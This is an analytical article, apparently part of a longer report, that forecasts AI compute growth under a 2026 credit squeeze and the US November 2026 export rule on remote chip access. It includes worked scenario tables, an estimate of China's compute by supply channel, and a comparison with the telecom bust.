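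Forecasters should give announcements of new data centres little weight. RegLayer, a company that tracks regulation, counted at least 47 large US data centre projects that were delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026, and Bernstein analysts considered only about 35% of the planned pipeline credible. Many of the projects RegLayer counted faced local opposition or had no power supply, so its count doesn't measure a loss of funding.

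Contracts are better evidence, but adding up the sums linked to them can count the same data centres several times. SB Energy has contracts that could bring in $430 billion, largely from OpenAI. It needs $174 billion to build what it has promised, and it has not yet completed a data centre. The same future payments can appear in both OpenAI's commitments and SB Energy's expected revenue, while the building costs appear in SB Energy's plans.

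A financing problem of a few months can also end a signed contract worth years of revenue. A neocloud that can't borrow will probably build late, and some customers may cancel if a data centre opens late. For example, Anthropic can leave a $45 billion agreement with the London neocloud Nscale if Nscale misses its deadlines for funding or delivery.

Hyperscalers' commitments are safer, although they bind the companies for a long time. At the end of September, Alphabet listed $924 billion of future purchases and $152 billion of leases not yet begun and other obligations. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that these commitments, which total about $1.08 trillion, extend past 2031. The total is more than five times Alphabet's 2026 capex, but it includes energy and inventory, so not all of it will go toward chips.

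### No confirmed cut in capex yet

Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their combined plans for the year fell from $720–745 billion in July to $720–740 billion in October. Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion, and Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late. ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026), in Russian, traces the delays to neoclouds. Microsoft's cut is the only reduction by a large buyer in the published plans, and Microsoft did not attribute it to a shortage of its own money.

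CoreWeave raised the lower end of its 2026 forecast from $35 billion to $37 billion during the squeeze because it expected to install equipment sooner (RTTNews, *CoreWeave Reports Wider Q3 Net Loss*, 2026). Nebius expects to spend $40–45 billion in 2027, according to IBTimes Australia's *Nebius Stock Plunges 11% Toward 52-Week Low* (2026), but it still has to secure most of the money for its expansion.

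As of early December 2026, no major buyer is known to have cut capex for lack of funding. But the latest spending figures run only to the end of the third quarter on 30 September, a week before CoreWeave's shares began to fall. Figures covering the squeeze will not appear until companies report their fourth quarter in early 2027.

Companies and analysts still expect capex to grow in 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet expects a significant increase. The research firm TrendForce raised its forecast for capex growth at nine American and Chinese cloud companies from 50% to 60%, which would take their total past $1.5 trillion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. The bank UBS was more cautious even before the squeeze. In July it expected hyperscalers' capex to grow 25% in 2027 and only 6% in 2028, according to Read's *Among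 AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*.

Investors are more pessimistic than the companies. In Bank of America's November survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a spending cut within six months, though total spending could still rise if only one company made a cut. None of the 180 technology executives PYMNTS surveyed at large US companies planned to cut their AI budgets, but that survey ran between May and July.

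### A worked cut

Suppose the stock of AI chips is 100 units of computing power and normally grows 2.5x a year. Buyers have already contracted for year one's additions of 150 units, so the stock reaches 250 whatever happens in the markets. In year two they either keep spending at year one's level or halve it, and spending stays at that level in year three. Price-performance rises 1.4x a year.

With flat spending, additions in year two are 150 × 1.4 = 210. With half the spending, they are 105. The stock equation in the baseline model then gives these totals:

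| End of year | No shock | Spending flat | Spending halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| 2 | 625 | 460 | 355 |
| 3 | About 1,560 | 754 | 502 |

If buyers halve their spending, the stock of compute still doubles in two years, but its growth slows from 2.5x a year to about 1.4x. If spending stays flat instead, growth slows to 1.84x in the first year and 1.64x in the second. In both cases, if spending then stays constant for long enough, growth settles near 1.4x a year, the rate at which price-performance improves.

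The same loss looks smaller when measured as a delay. Without a shock, the stock would have passed 754 a little over two months into year three, so two years of flat spending set the stock back by about nine and a half months. Two years at half the spending set it back by about 15 months.

The contracted year corresponds roughly to 2027 in the baseline. The world's stock would reach 345 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2028 without a shock, 253 million if spending stayed flat, and 195 million if it halved. If hyperscalers had to rely on their own cash and spending fell by a fifth, the units in the table would reach 418 in year two and 653 in year three.

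The results depend only moderately on price-performance. If it rose 1.3x a year because manufacturing improved more slowly, the year-three totals would be 699 and 474. Chip sellers could offset part of a spending cut by lowering prices. If hardware cost 30% less than expected, half the spending would buy 150 units in year two instead of 105, and the stock would reach 400. However, Nvidia would be unlikely to offer such a discount while customers are still waiting for chips.

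If cancelled contracts meant that a fifth of the contracted 150 units never arrived, the stock would be 30 units lower at the end of every year. Some of those chips would probably go to other buyers, and the cancellations matter less than whether spending recovers.

A funding cut affects training runs later than it affects the stock of chips. For a developer the size of OpenAI, whose fleet follows the same path as the stock, most of the chips for a run ending in late 2028 would already be running when the cut took effect. The central forecast for that run would drop from 2.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP to about 2.3 × 10²⁸ if spending stayed flat, or 2.0 × 10²⁸ if it halved. For a run ending in late 2029, the forecast would drop from about 6.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP to 4.0 × 10²⁸ or 2.8 × 10²⁸, respectively.

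### How a developer can hide the loss

A developer can keep its largest run growing for a while by giving it a larger share of the developer's chips. In the central forecast, that share is 15%. If spending stayed flat, the developer would have to raise it to 20% in year two, 31% in year three and 50% in year four to match the run it would have trained without a shock. If spending halved, it would need 26%, 47% and 83% in those years.

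About half of OpenAI's compute serves customers, so using 20% or 26% of the total for one training run looks feasible. Using 47% would stop nearly all other research, and 83% would mean turning most customers away, which would reduce revenue just when the developer had trouble raising money. Longer runs could help a little, since extending a run from seven months to nine adds 29% to its compute.

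The largest training run is therefore a poor early warning. It could stay on trend for one or two years after the stock of chips had fallen behind, then drop suddenly when the developer had no more to divert. Tighter usage limits for customers might be an earlier sign, though a developer with fast-growing demand would impose them too.

### Cheap chips and who gets them

When a neocloud goes bankrupt, its chips still work, and lenders that hold them as collateral can sell them, perhaps for much less than the neocloud paid. A buyer who pays half price can charge lower rents and still make money, so developers who could not afford a large training run before may be able to afford one.

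The number of chips a failed neocloud leaves behind limits what other developers can train with them. Nscale had 25,000 advanced AI chips running in August. A developer that took over that many chips from a failed company could train a model with about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation, even if each chip were no faster than an H100. That is nearly four times the compute of GPT-4, but only about a three-hundredth of the central forecast for the largest run of 2028. Chips from failed neoclouds could allow several more developers to compete behind the leaders, but anyone who wanted to train the largest model would have to collect chips from many sites and connect them.

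Bankruptcies also don't by themselves make chips cheaper to rent. If a neocloud fails because it borrowed too much, but customers still want every chip it has, whoever buys the chips can keep charging the same rent. Rents fall only if demand also falls or supply overtakes it.

Most of the evidence still suggests that AI chips are scarce. CoreWeave reported that rents for its older chips rose 30–50% from the second quarter to the third. The company benefits from the impression of scarcity, but Barron's also found that demand for rented servers exceeded supply in November. However, Freedom Bunker reports that an unusually large number of advanced chips already in use came up for sale in late November, and mentions a reported cut in SpaceX's rents. It links the sales to new export rules, and nobody has yet documented failed firms selling large numbers of chips cheaply.

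### How far the telecom bust is a guide

In the late 1990s, American telecommunications companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable for the internet. Technology shares peaked in March 2000, and the market for risky telecom debt dried up over the following year. In the quarter ending April 2001, sales at Cisco, the leading maker of network equipment, fell 30% from the previous quarter, and the company wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory. Capital spending by American telecom companies roughly halved between 2000 and 2003. The carriers Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002.

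Cisco's sales dropped about a year after share prices peaked. That is near the fast end of the range estimated above, which is about nine months to just over two years from a loss of confidence to lower chip deliveries. Network equipment was easier to get in 2000 than AI memory is now, so customers had less reason to keep their orders.

If AI spending halved evenly over the three years after the contracted year, roughly as telecom spending did, the stock in the worked example would reach about 417 in year two and 602 in year three. Halving spending within a single year would be considerably more abrupt than the telecom bust. Chipmakers protected spending on new process nodes during the 2001 slump, so it is reasonable to assume that price-performance would keep rising.

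Telecom networks kept their capacity after their owners failed. Internet traffic kept roughly doubling each year, and new owners bought networks very cheaply. Singapore Technologies Telemedia paid $250 million for a 61.5% stake in Global Crossing, which had reported assets of about $22 billion. The fibre stayed useful for decades, but AI chips lose most of their value within a few years, so anyone who buys them in a slump has to put them to use quickly.

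The clearest difference between telecoms then and AI now is how much of the equipment is in use. Estimates from 2001 and 2002 put the share of long-distance fibre carrying traffic below 5%, and wholesale prices for capacity were already falling steeply. Carriers could stop building for years without running out of capacity. AI developers are still short of chips, so a pause in building would soon hurt them.

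Many of the telecom companies that failed had little income apart from the networks they were building, while Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta could pay for most of their AI spending from existing businesses. Neoclouds look more like the telecom carriers. Some also rely on support from their suppliers, as the carriers did when the equipment maker Lucent promised its customers about $8 billion in loans. A supplier that lends to its customers loses both the sale and the loan if they can't pay. Nvidia is much richer than Lucent was, but several of its customers depend on OpenAI's revenue because of OpenAI's $750 billion of commitments.

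## Forecasting after a sudden change in export controls

A loss of funding reduces compute mainly by cutting future orders. An export rule can do the same, but it can also cut a developer off from chips it already uses in another company's data centre abroad. In November 2026 the United States issued a rule of that kind, aimed mostly at China. It could set China's compute growth back by several months while hardly changing the world's total, so a forecaster has to estimate the effects on China and on the world separately.

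### Four years of rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which advanced chips companies may export and to whom. It has changed its policy on AI chips every year since 2022.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricted exports to China of the fastest AI chips, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, and of equipment for making advanced chips |
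| October 2023 | BIS added the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rule |
| December 2024 | BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment |
| January 2025 | One rule required licences for AI chips almost worldwide, but BIS never enforced it. Another made chip factories check whom they were making advanced chips for |
| April 2025 | Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, began to need a licence |
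| January 2026 | BIS loosened its policy and agreed to consider exports of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X case by case |
| November 2026 | BIS extended the controls to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad |

The first rule stopped much less than its wording suggested. It covered only chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed of connections between chips, so Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which kept their arithmetic speed but had slower connections. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought about 155,000 H100-equivalents of these chips in one year. That was about two and a half times what they had bought in the two years before the controls, partly because ChatGPT had raised demand everywhere.

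After BIS closed that gap, Nvidia sold China about 1.5 million H20s. Each has only about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed, so together they count as 224,000 H100-equivalents. But the H20 reads its memory very quickly, which makes it good at running trained models for users, so the count is too low for that purpose. A 2022 forecast that legal imports would drop to zero would have been wrong both before and after BIS closed the gap.

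### What the November 2026 rule restricts

BIS released the new rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to bring remote access into line with existing controls on chip shipments. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad if the supplier knows that the site gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). The same applies to companies from Macau and 21 other countries under US arms embargoes, including Russia and Iran. A subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese.

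TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it handles:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

TPP of an H100 ≈ 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A chip that runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers gets the same score in both formats, so manufacturers can't change the score by advertising a different format. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, which news reports usually round to 750. Running for 90 days at 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would perform about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a ninth of the compute used to train GPT-4. The threshold is therefore far below what a developer needs to train a frontier model today.

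Sites that share work over a network count as one site, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A Chinese company could still rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites, which might be enough to serve customers but would be little use for training one large model.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will pass them on to China. Buyers headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that don't "face future export restrictions", which matters most to operators planning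 to buy more American chips.

The rule also removes most of the ways a factory could clear Chinese-designed chips without a licence. TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and some phone makers, according to a Financial Times report cited in ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*.

The rule could be weaker in practice because it exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, the software that ranks videos or products. One company, probably ByteDance, accounts for 69% of the revenue of DayOne, which runs the two largest sites in the Malaysian state of Johor. If BIS accepts a broad definition of a recommender, much of DayOne's capacity could stay in use. ChinaTalk also points out that the rule does not yet cover data centres inside the US.

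The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to tell companies that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. BIS had also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if it already had them. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting of the rule, but the Commerce Department has to enforce it, and ChinaTalk doubts that Commerce will do so firmly.

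### China's compute as a sum of channels

China gets AI compute through four channels: licensed imports, smuggling, renting abroad and domestic production. A rule affects each of them differently, so a forecast for the country should add up separate forecasts:

China's compute = licensed imports + smuggled chips + rented chips + domestic chips

The estimates below come from ChinaTalk's count of April 2026. The last two columns are judgements.

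| Channel | H100-equivalents (90% range) | How fast a new rule takes effect | Likely replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed imports | 460,000 (395,000 to 570,000) | At once for new chips, never for those already in China | Weaker chips that comply with the rule |
| Smuggled chips | 450,000 (190,000 to 1.3 million) | Months, and only with enforcement | New intermediaries |
| Rented chips abroad | 1.03 million (600,000 to 1.8 million) | Weeks for new leases, about three months for existing ones | Sites in the US, small clusters, concealed tenants |
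| Domestic chips | 900,000 (560,000 to 1.1 million) | A year or more, through equipment and memory | Chinese equipment and memory |

Most export rules reduce the flow of new chips into a country. If the US blocks H20 sales to China, the H20s already there keep working. A rule on renting chips abroad can also reduce the compute a country already uses, because a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia would lose access to them. Of these measures, only a rental rule can lower a country's available compute within a few months.

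The total comes to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or about a seventh of all the AI chips companies worldwide had bought by the end of 2025. A companion article in ChinaTalk arrived at the same figure by estimating how much computing China's AI industry needs, although its writer admits to a good deal of guessing. A Chinese government speech, cited in a reader's comment on the first article, provides another check. It put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million in the three channels inside China.

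Smuggling is the hardest channel to measure. ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after prosecutors uncovered a single scheme, so the estimate depends heavily on which schemes are discovered. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median of 660,000 through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade records also suggest that the amounts are large. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

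### A licence is not a delivery

Forecasts of licensed imports were easy to get wrong in 2026 because the US government, the Chinese government and the seller each had to agree before a chip arrived. Otherwise, this should be the easiest channel to forecast, since governments and listed companies keep records.

The US conditions were strict but not prohibitive. Shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half of what its maker had shipped to American customers, according to the Federal Register (2026). Each chip also had to pass through the US for testing and faced a 25% tariff, according to Financial Express (2026). By 11 May BIS had approved 21 applications, according to a congressional report summarised by the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Quảng Ninh (2026). Tencent and its subsidiaries received the right to 150,000 chips, Alibaba 75,000 and Baidu 43,000.

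| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Requested in the applications | More than 3.4 million |
| US approvals by 11 May 2026 | 879,868 |
| In storage in Hong Kong in November | About 600,000 |
| Total that Beijing might let in | Fewer than 200,000 |
| Deliveries to each of several large internet companies | About 10,000 |

The last three rows come from *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. It relies on unnamed sources and, for the 200,000 figure, on an earlier report by The Information. Beijing held the chips back because it did not want Chinese companies to depend more on American technology. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so the approved chips would have added roughly 880,000 H100-equivalents, more than China had obtained from all earlier licensed imports. Beijing was prepared to let in less than a quarter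 of that number.

Nvidia's accounts don't establish how many chips arrived. The company sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter ending on 25 October, or about 80,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each. At that price, the 600,000 chips reportedly stored in Hong Kong would have cost about $18 billion, far more than that quarter's sales. Nvidia may have sold some of the stored chips in earlier quarters, or may not yet count them as sold, or the report may be too high.

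On 17 November Nvidia stopped these shipments. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason. Three days later the US Treasury secretary said he saw no need for further limits on older Nvidia chips, so the licensing policy had not changed. A forecaster who tracked only US policy would have missed both the Chinese refusal and Nvidia's halt.

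By October, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had already turned to a substitute, ordering more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a less powerful graphics card that complies with the rules. The orders had a total list price of over $35 billion, nearly 15 times the value of the quarter's licensed sales. What happened with the H200 is a good reason to wait for deliveries before counting these cards.

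### How much China rents, and how quickly it can lose it

Southeast Asia matters more to Chinese AI than you would expect from its share of the chips. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips there, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Rented chips in the region are probably suitable for large training runs despite the distance, because the chips in a cluster exchange data with each other, and a delay of a few tens of milliseconds between Johor and Beijing hardly affects them. ChinaTalk assumed otherwise in April, but in November it counted rented clusters among the best that Chinese developers have.

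The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expects rented chips to make up a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. According to ServerNews, the forecast is for China's total to rise from 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027, and the rented part from 1 million to 2.8 million.

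ChinaTalk's estimate of the rented share fell from more than a third in April to about a fifth in November. Its estimate of rented compute rose slightly, to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, but it now counts far more compute in the other channels. Among clusters large enough for frontier training, it still puts the rented share at a third. A forecaster should therefore check what the total includes before using any of these percentages.

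Growth in rented compute is even less certain. The Institute for Progress expected the amount rented to almost triple in a year. The research firm SemiAnalysis, also cited by ChinaTalk, expected overseas leasing by China's largest cloud companies only to double to nearly 4 GW by 2029. Both forecasts assumed that renting would remain legal.

Companies began to react before the rule existed. In early November, after US officials expressed concern, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent. Even if those chips were no faster than H100s, using all of them for 90 days could train a model with about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than half the training compute of Grok 4. *China's Nvidia H200 Bottleneck Deepens* (Sen) reports that Nvidia also asked its data centre partners to earn at least 51% of their cloud revenue from customers outside China.

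By early December there were signs of an effect. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI had postponed releases for lack of chips and that data centres in the region had spare capacity. One developer's delays could have other causes. The spare capacity is better evidence, because data centre operators have an obvious reason to fill it if the law allows.

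How much of the rented compute China finally loses depends on three fractions:

share lost = share that the rule covers × share refused a licence × share that does not leak

As an illustration, if the rule covers 95% of the capacity, BIS refuses 80% of that, and 65% of the refused capacity goes out of use, China loses 49% of the total. The recommender exemption lowers the share the rule covers, and hidden ownership lowers the share of refused capacity that goes out of use. Leakage through one intermediary can be large: Megaspeed, a Singapore company under criminal investigation in the US, reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips.

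As long as the rule doesn't cover renting compute inside the US, that is the most obvious replacement for Chinese companies. The Carnegie Endowment thinks they probably do this already but prefer to rent in other countries, because US agencies can collect intelligence more easily inside the US. That preference could weaken if they can't rent elsewhere.

### How many months the rule costs

Suppose China has 100 units of compute, of which it rents 25, and the rule takes away half of the rented part. It has 87.5 units left. The time it needs to get back to 100 is

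months lost = 12 × ln(100 ÷ 87.5) ÷ ln(growth per year)

This assumes that all remaining sources of supply keep growing at the same rate. In the opposite case, only domestic production grows, because licensed and smuggled supplies have also stalled. If domestic chips make up 35 of the 100 units, they have to reach 47.5 to offset the loss.

| Growth per year | Months lost if all remaining channels grow | Months lost if only domestic chips grow |
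|---|---|---|
| 1.25x | 7.2 | 16.4 |
| 1.5x | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| 2x | 2.3 | 5.3 |
| 3x | 1.5 | 3.3 |

The same loss of compute delays a country much longer if its compute is growing slowly. The Institute for Progress forecasts that channels other than renting will grow about 1.7x in 2027, which gives a delay of about three months in the first column. The second column is probably too pessimistic for 2027, since smugglers will still get some chips.

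The calculation treats the loss as a single event, but the rule also prevents future leases. If rented compute would have reached 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 but only half of that is available, China's total is 7.4 million instead of 8.8 million, a delay of 3.2 months. If rented compute would have grown as slowly as SemiAnalysis expected, the delay is about 2.4 months. If China lost all its rented compute under the faster forecast, the delay would be about seven months.

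ChinaTalk's model gives a larger effect. For every 10% of the rented compute that the rule blocks, the compute available for frontier training falls a little over a month behind by the end of 2028, so blocking half would put it five or six months behind. The model counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, of which China rents a larger share, and it allows another year for the loss to build up. The two results are compatible, and the higher one is better for forecasting China's largest training run.

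Beijing could roughly replace this loss by admitting the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, which are equivalent to about half of the chips that China rents. That assumes Nvidia's halt does not prevent their delivery. Chinese import policy therefore matters as much to the 2027 forecast as American enforcement does.

A country's lag in training compute can also be much longer than its lag in model capability. According to ServerNews, the US has about 16 times as much training compute as China, a gap that would take China more than four years to close at 1.9x a year even if US compute stayed constant. Yet the Institute for Progress puts the best Chinese models only about six and a half months behind the best US ones. It attributes much of this closeness to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of a stronger one.

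### What Chinese factories can add

Huawei designs most of China's AI chips. By ChinaTalk's count, Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C account for about 700,000 of the 900,000 domestic H100-equivalents, with Alibaba, Cambricon, Baidu and others supplying the rest. The count uses official specifications, which the chips may not meet.

Huawei's main problem has been making enough chips, not their price. Its 910B was a third as fast as Nvidia's H100 and cost a third as much, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Even if Nvidia made all of the roughly 33 million H100-equivalents that the baseline adds that year, Huawei's output would be below 1.3 million.

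Three inputs could set that limit: fab capacity, equipment and memory. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has no EUV machines, so it makes its 7 nm chips with several rounds of older lithography. But SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if it used all of its advanced capacity for them. It would have to give up phone chips and everything else it makes with that capacity, but the figure suggests that fabs have some room to spare.

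Epoch AI considers memory the tighter constraint. The December 2024 rule cut Chinese companies off from legal imports of high-bandwidth memory. It also covered more of the equipment a Chinese memory maker would need to produce its own, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). Epoch AI does not expect Chinese production to catch up with Nvidia by 2030.

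Domestic chips make up for the loss of rented ones only if they are additional to what was already planned. Huawei planned most of its 2027 output before the new rule, so that output already belongs in the baseline. While memory supply limits production, new orders can't add many more chips.

### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued for years that keeping American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors. This is plausible, because if Alibaba can't buy from Nvidia, it has to buy from Huawei, which can spend the revenue on better chips. Shay Boloor, an investment strategist whom Sen quotes, makes a similar point about captive customers.

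Some recent evidence is consistent with this. Institute for Progress researchers wrote that Huawei did not plan to release a chip matching the H200 until the last quarter of 2027. Huawei has since said that its Ascend 960DT will be available in the first quarter of that year, three quarters early. DeepSeek plans to train its next major model, V5, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027. Both are plans, and they don't show how many chips Huawei can make.

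China was building up its chip industry before any of these export controls. The government set up a large national investment fund for chips in 2014, and Huawei launched its first Ascend 910 in 2019. Beijing's refusal to admit H200s also protects Huawei's market, even when Washington allows their sale. Some of the growth that people attribute to American controls would therefore have happened without them.

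More importantly, a ban on Nvidia's chips increases demand for Huawei's, while a ban on memory and chipmaking equipment reduces Huawei's supply. Demand inside China already far exceeds supply, so Chinese chipmakers hardly need a further shortage to find customers. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) there, three times the price a year earlier.

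The argument is stronger over a longer period. A guaranteed market makes it safer to invest in Chinese memory and equipment, and because fabs take years to build, decisions made in 2026 could raise output around 2030. The effect can't be estimated precisely because nobody can observe how fast the industry would have grown without the controls. For a forecast to the end of 2028, it seems reasonable to assume no extra output from this effect. For 2030 and after, the upper end of the range should be higher than it would be without the rule.

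### Who gets the chips instead

The effect on everyone else depends on whether chips are scarce. If they are, a chip that can't go to a Chinese tenant in Malaysia goes to the next buyer, and world chip production stays the same. If demand is what limits sales, there is no next buyer, and manufacturers eventually make fewer chips.

The investment bank Jefferies and Nvidia disagree on this point. Jefferies forecast that the November rule could reduce Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). Kress told investors that the rule would not affect total revenue, because Nvidia had a large backlog of orders for newer chips. Both could be right if Jefferies counted the orders Nvidia loses without subtracting their replacements, which it may have done. If it did subtract them, it expects far fewer replacement orders than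 Nvidia does.

Nvidia has an interest in reassuring investors, but most of the evidence for late 2026 supports Kress. Buyers had reserved nearly all AI memory for the next two years, and rents for older chips were still rising in the third quarter. Her case would weaken if the credit squeeze reached buyers larger than the neoclouds.

Even the pessimistic view changes the world forecast very little. Nvidia's data centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to October, or about $430 billion a year, so $62 billion is about 14% of it. If Nvidia lost the whole amount and every other chip designer lost the same fraction of its sales, additions in 2027 would fall from 83 million H100-equivalents to about 71 million. The world's stock at the end of the year would fall from 137 million to 125 million, a delay of a little over a month.

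Installed chips are harder to reallocate than new ones. Nvidia can send next month's production to Texas, but a data centre operator in Johor has to find new tenants for its existing racks. The spare capacity there shows that this takes time even in a tight market. If half of the chips that China rents stood idle, along with the 600,000 in Hong Kong, about 1.2 million H100-equivalents would be temporarily out of use, or 2% of the baseline stock for the end of 2026.

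The licensing requirement for the five countries affects who the new tenants are likely to be. American cloud companies can still bring chips into Malaysia without a licence, while local operators have to apply and wait, so some capacity will probably pass from operators with Chinese customers to hyperscalers, and then to American developers.

China could also respond in a way that reduces chip output for everyone. Its commerce ministry has promised countermeasures but has not specified them. If they restricted materials that fabs outside China need, they would directly reduce the supply of chips, and demand from other buyers would not offset that loss.

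## Combining the two shocks and checking the forecast

While chips are scarce, other customers buy the chips that the November export rule keeps from Chinese companies. A credit squeeze can end that scarcity, and the rule would then reduce the world's total as well as China's. A forecaster who estimates each shock separately and multiplies the results will miss this interaction.

### Four combinations of credit and export rules

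Suppose chipmakers can supply 100 units of computing power in a year and buyers can pay for 130, including 20 that Chinese companies would rent abroad. A strict export rule removes those 20 units of demand, and a credit squeeze cuts all demand by 30%. Sales equal supply or demand, whichever is lower.

| Credit | Export rules | Demand | Sales | What limits the world's compute | What limits China's compute |
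|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Loose | 130 | 100 | Memory | Chip supply and Beijing's import approvals |
| Easy | Strict | 110 | 100 | Memory | Access to foreign chips, and memory for Chinese ones |
| Tight | Loose | 91 | 91 | Buyers' money | Chinese companies' budgets |
| Tight | Strict | 77 | 77 | The number of buyers with both money and permission | Access to foreign chips, even if some stand idle |

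In this invented example, the export rule alone doesn't change sales, and the funding squeeze alone cuts them from 100 units to 91. Multiplying the two effects therefore predicts sales of 91 when both shocks hit, but in the example sales fall to 77. Nobody publishes how much demand goes unmet, so it is hard to say how severe a real squeeze would have to be for the shocks to compound like this. Lower prices would also bring some buyers back.

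The rule also makes it harder for operators to replace customers lost in a slump. An operator in Johor that lost an American customer could once have offered the chips to a Chinese one. That change of use can now require a licence even for chips already installed, according to National Law Review. An S&P analyst quoted in Toyo Keizai's *中国依存"が裏目に出た東南アジアのAIデータセンター* puts the rule's threshold at roughly one megawatt of contracted power, which most data centres exceed.

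An export rule can cause a funding shock. The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* (2026) reports that lenders froze a $480 million loan for Nvidia hardware used by ByteDance while they studied the rule. It also cites an estimate by the bank Natixis that 32% of working data centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has links to China, or 63% if every unidentified tenant is Chinese. Operators have little room to lose revenue. One that buys a cluster of Nvidia's B200 chips mostly with debt has to rent it out about 80% of the time to cover its monthly costs, and would have to rent it out all the time if rents fell by a fifth.

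So far this looks like a regional problem. Lenders have provided $48 billion in syndicated loans to South-East Asian data centres since 2023, less than a tenth of the AI-related debt that companies issued worldwide in 2026 alone.

In early December 2026, export rules were strict, and credit was still easy for the companies that buy most of the chips. Barron's, in the article that Mint republished, argues that capital and politics had already replaced equipment and energy as the chokepoint. That is true of neoclouds, but memory still looks like the tighter limit for the market as a whole. Nvidia's commitments to buy future supplies rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly because of long-term memory contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Nvidia would be unlikely to commit to such purchases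 if it expected to run out of customers.

Memory prices are more useful than rents for telling whether chips or funding are scarce. If buyers ran out of money, chip orders would fall and memory would get cheaper. Rents rise whether too few chips exist or too few operators can borrow to buy them.

### One distribution from three scenarios

The funding scenarios give three paths for the world's stock of chips, which starts at 100 units. To combine them, a forecaster multiplies each path by its probability and adds the results. For illustration, suppose there is a 50% chance of no cut, a 35% chance that spending stays flat after the contracted year, and a 15% chance that it halves:

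expected stock in year two = 0.50 × 625 + 0.35 × 460 + 0.15 × 355 ≈ 527

| End of year | No cut | Spending flat | Spending halved | Expected stock | Compared with no cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | The same |
| 2 | 625 | 460 | 355 | 527 | 16% lower |
| 3 | About 1,560 | 754 | 502 | About 1,120 | 28% lower |

The year-three average of 1,120 is a poor prediction because none of the paths ends near it. A power company that built for the average would have far too little capacity if funding held and about 50% too much if spending stayed flat.

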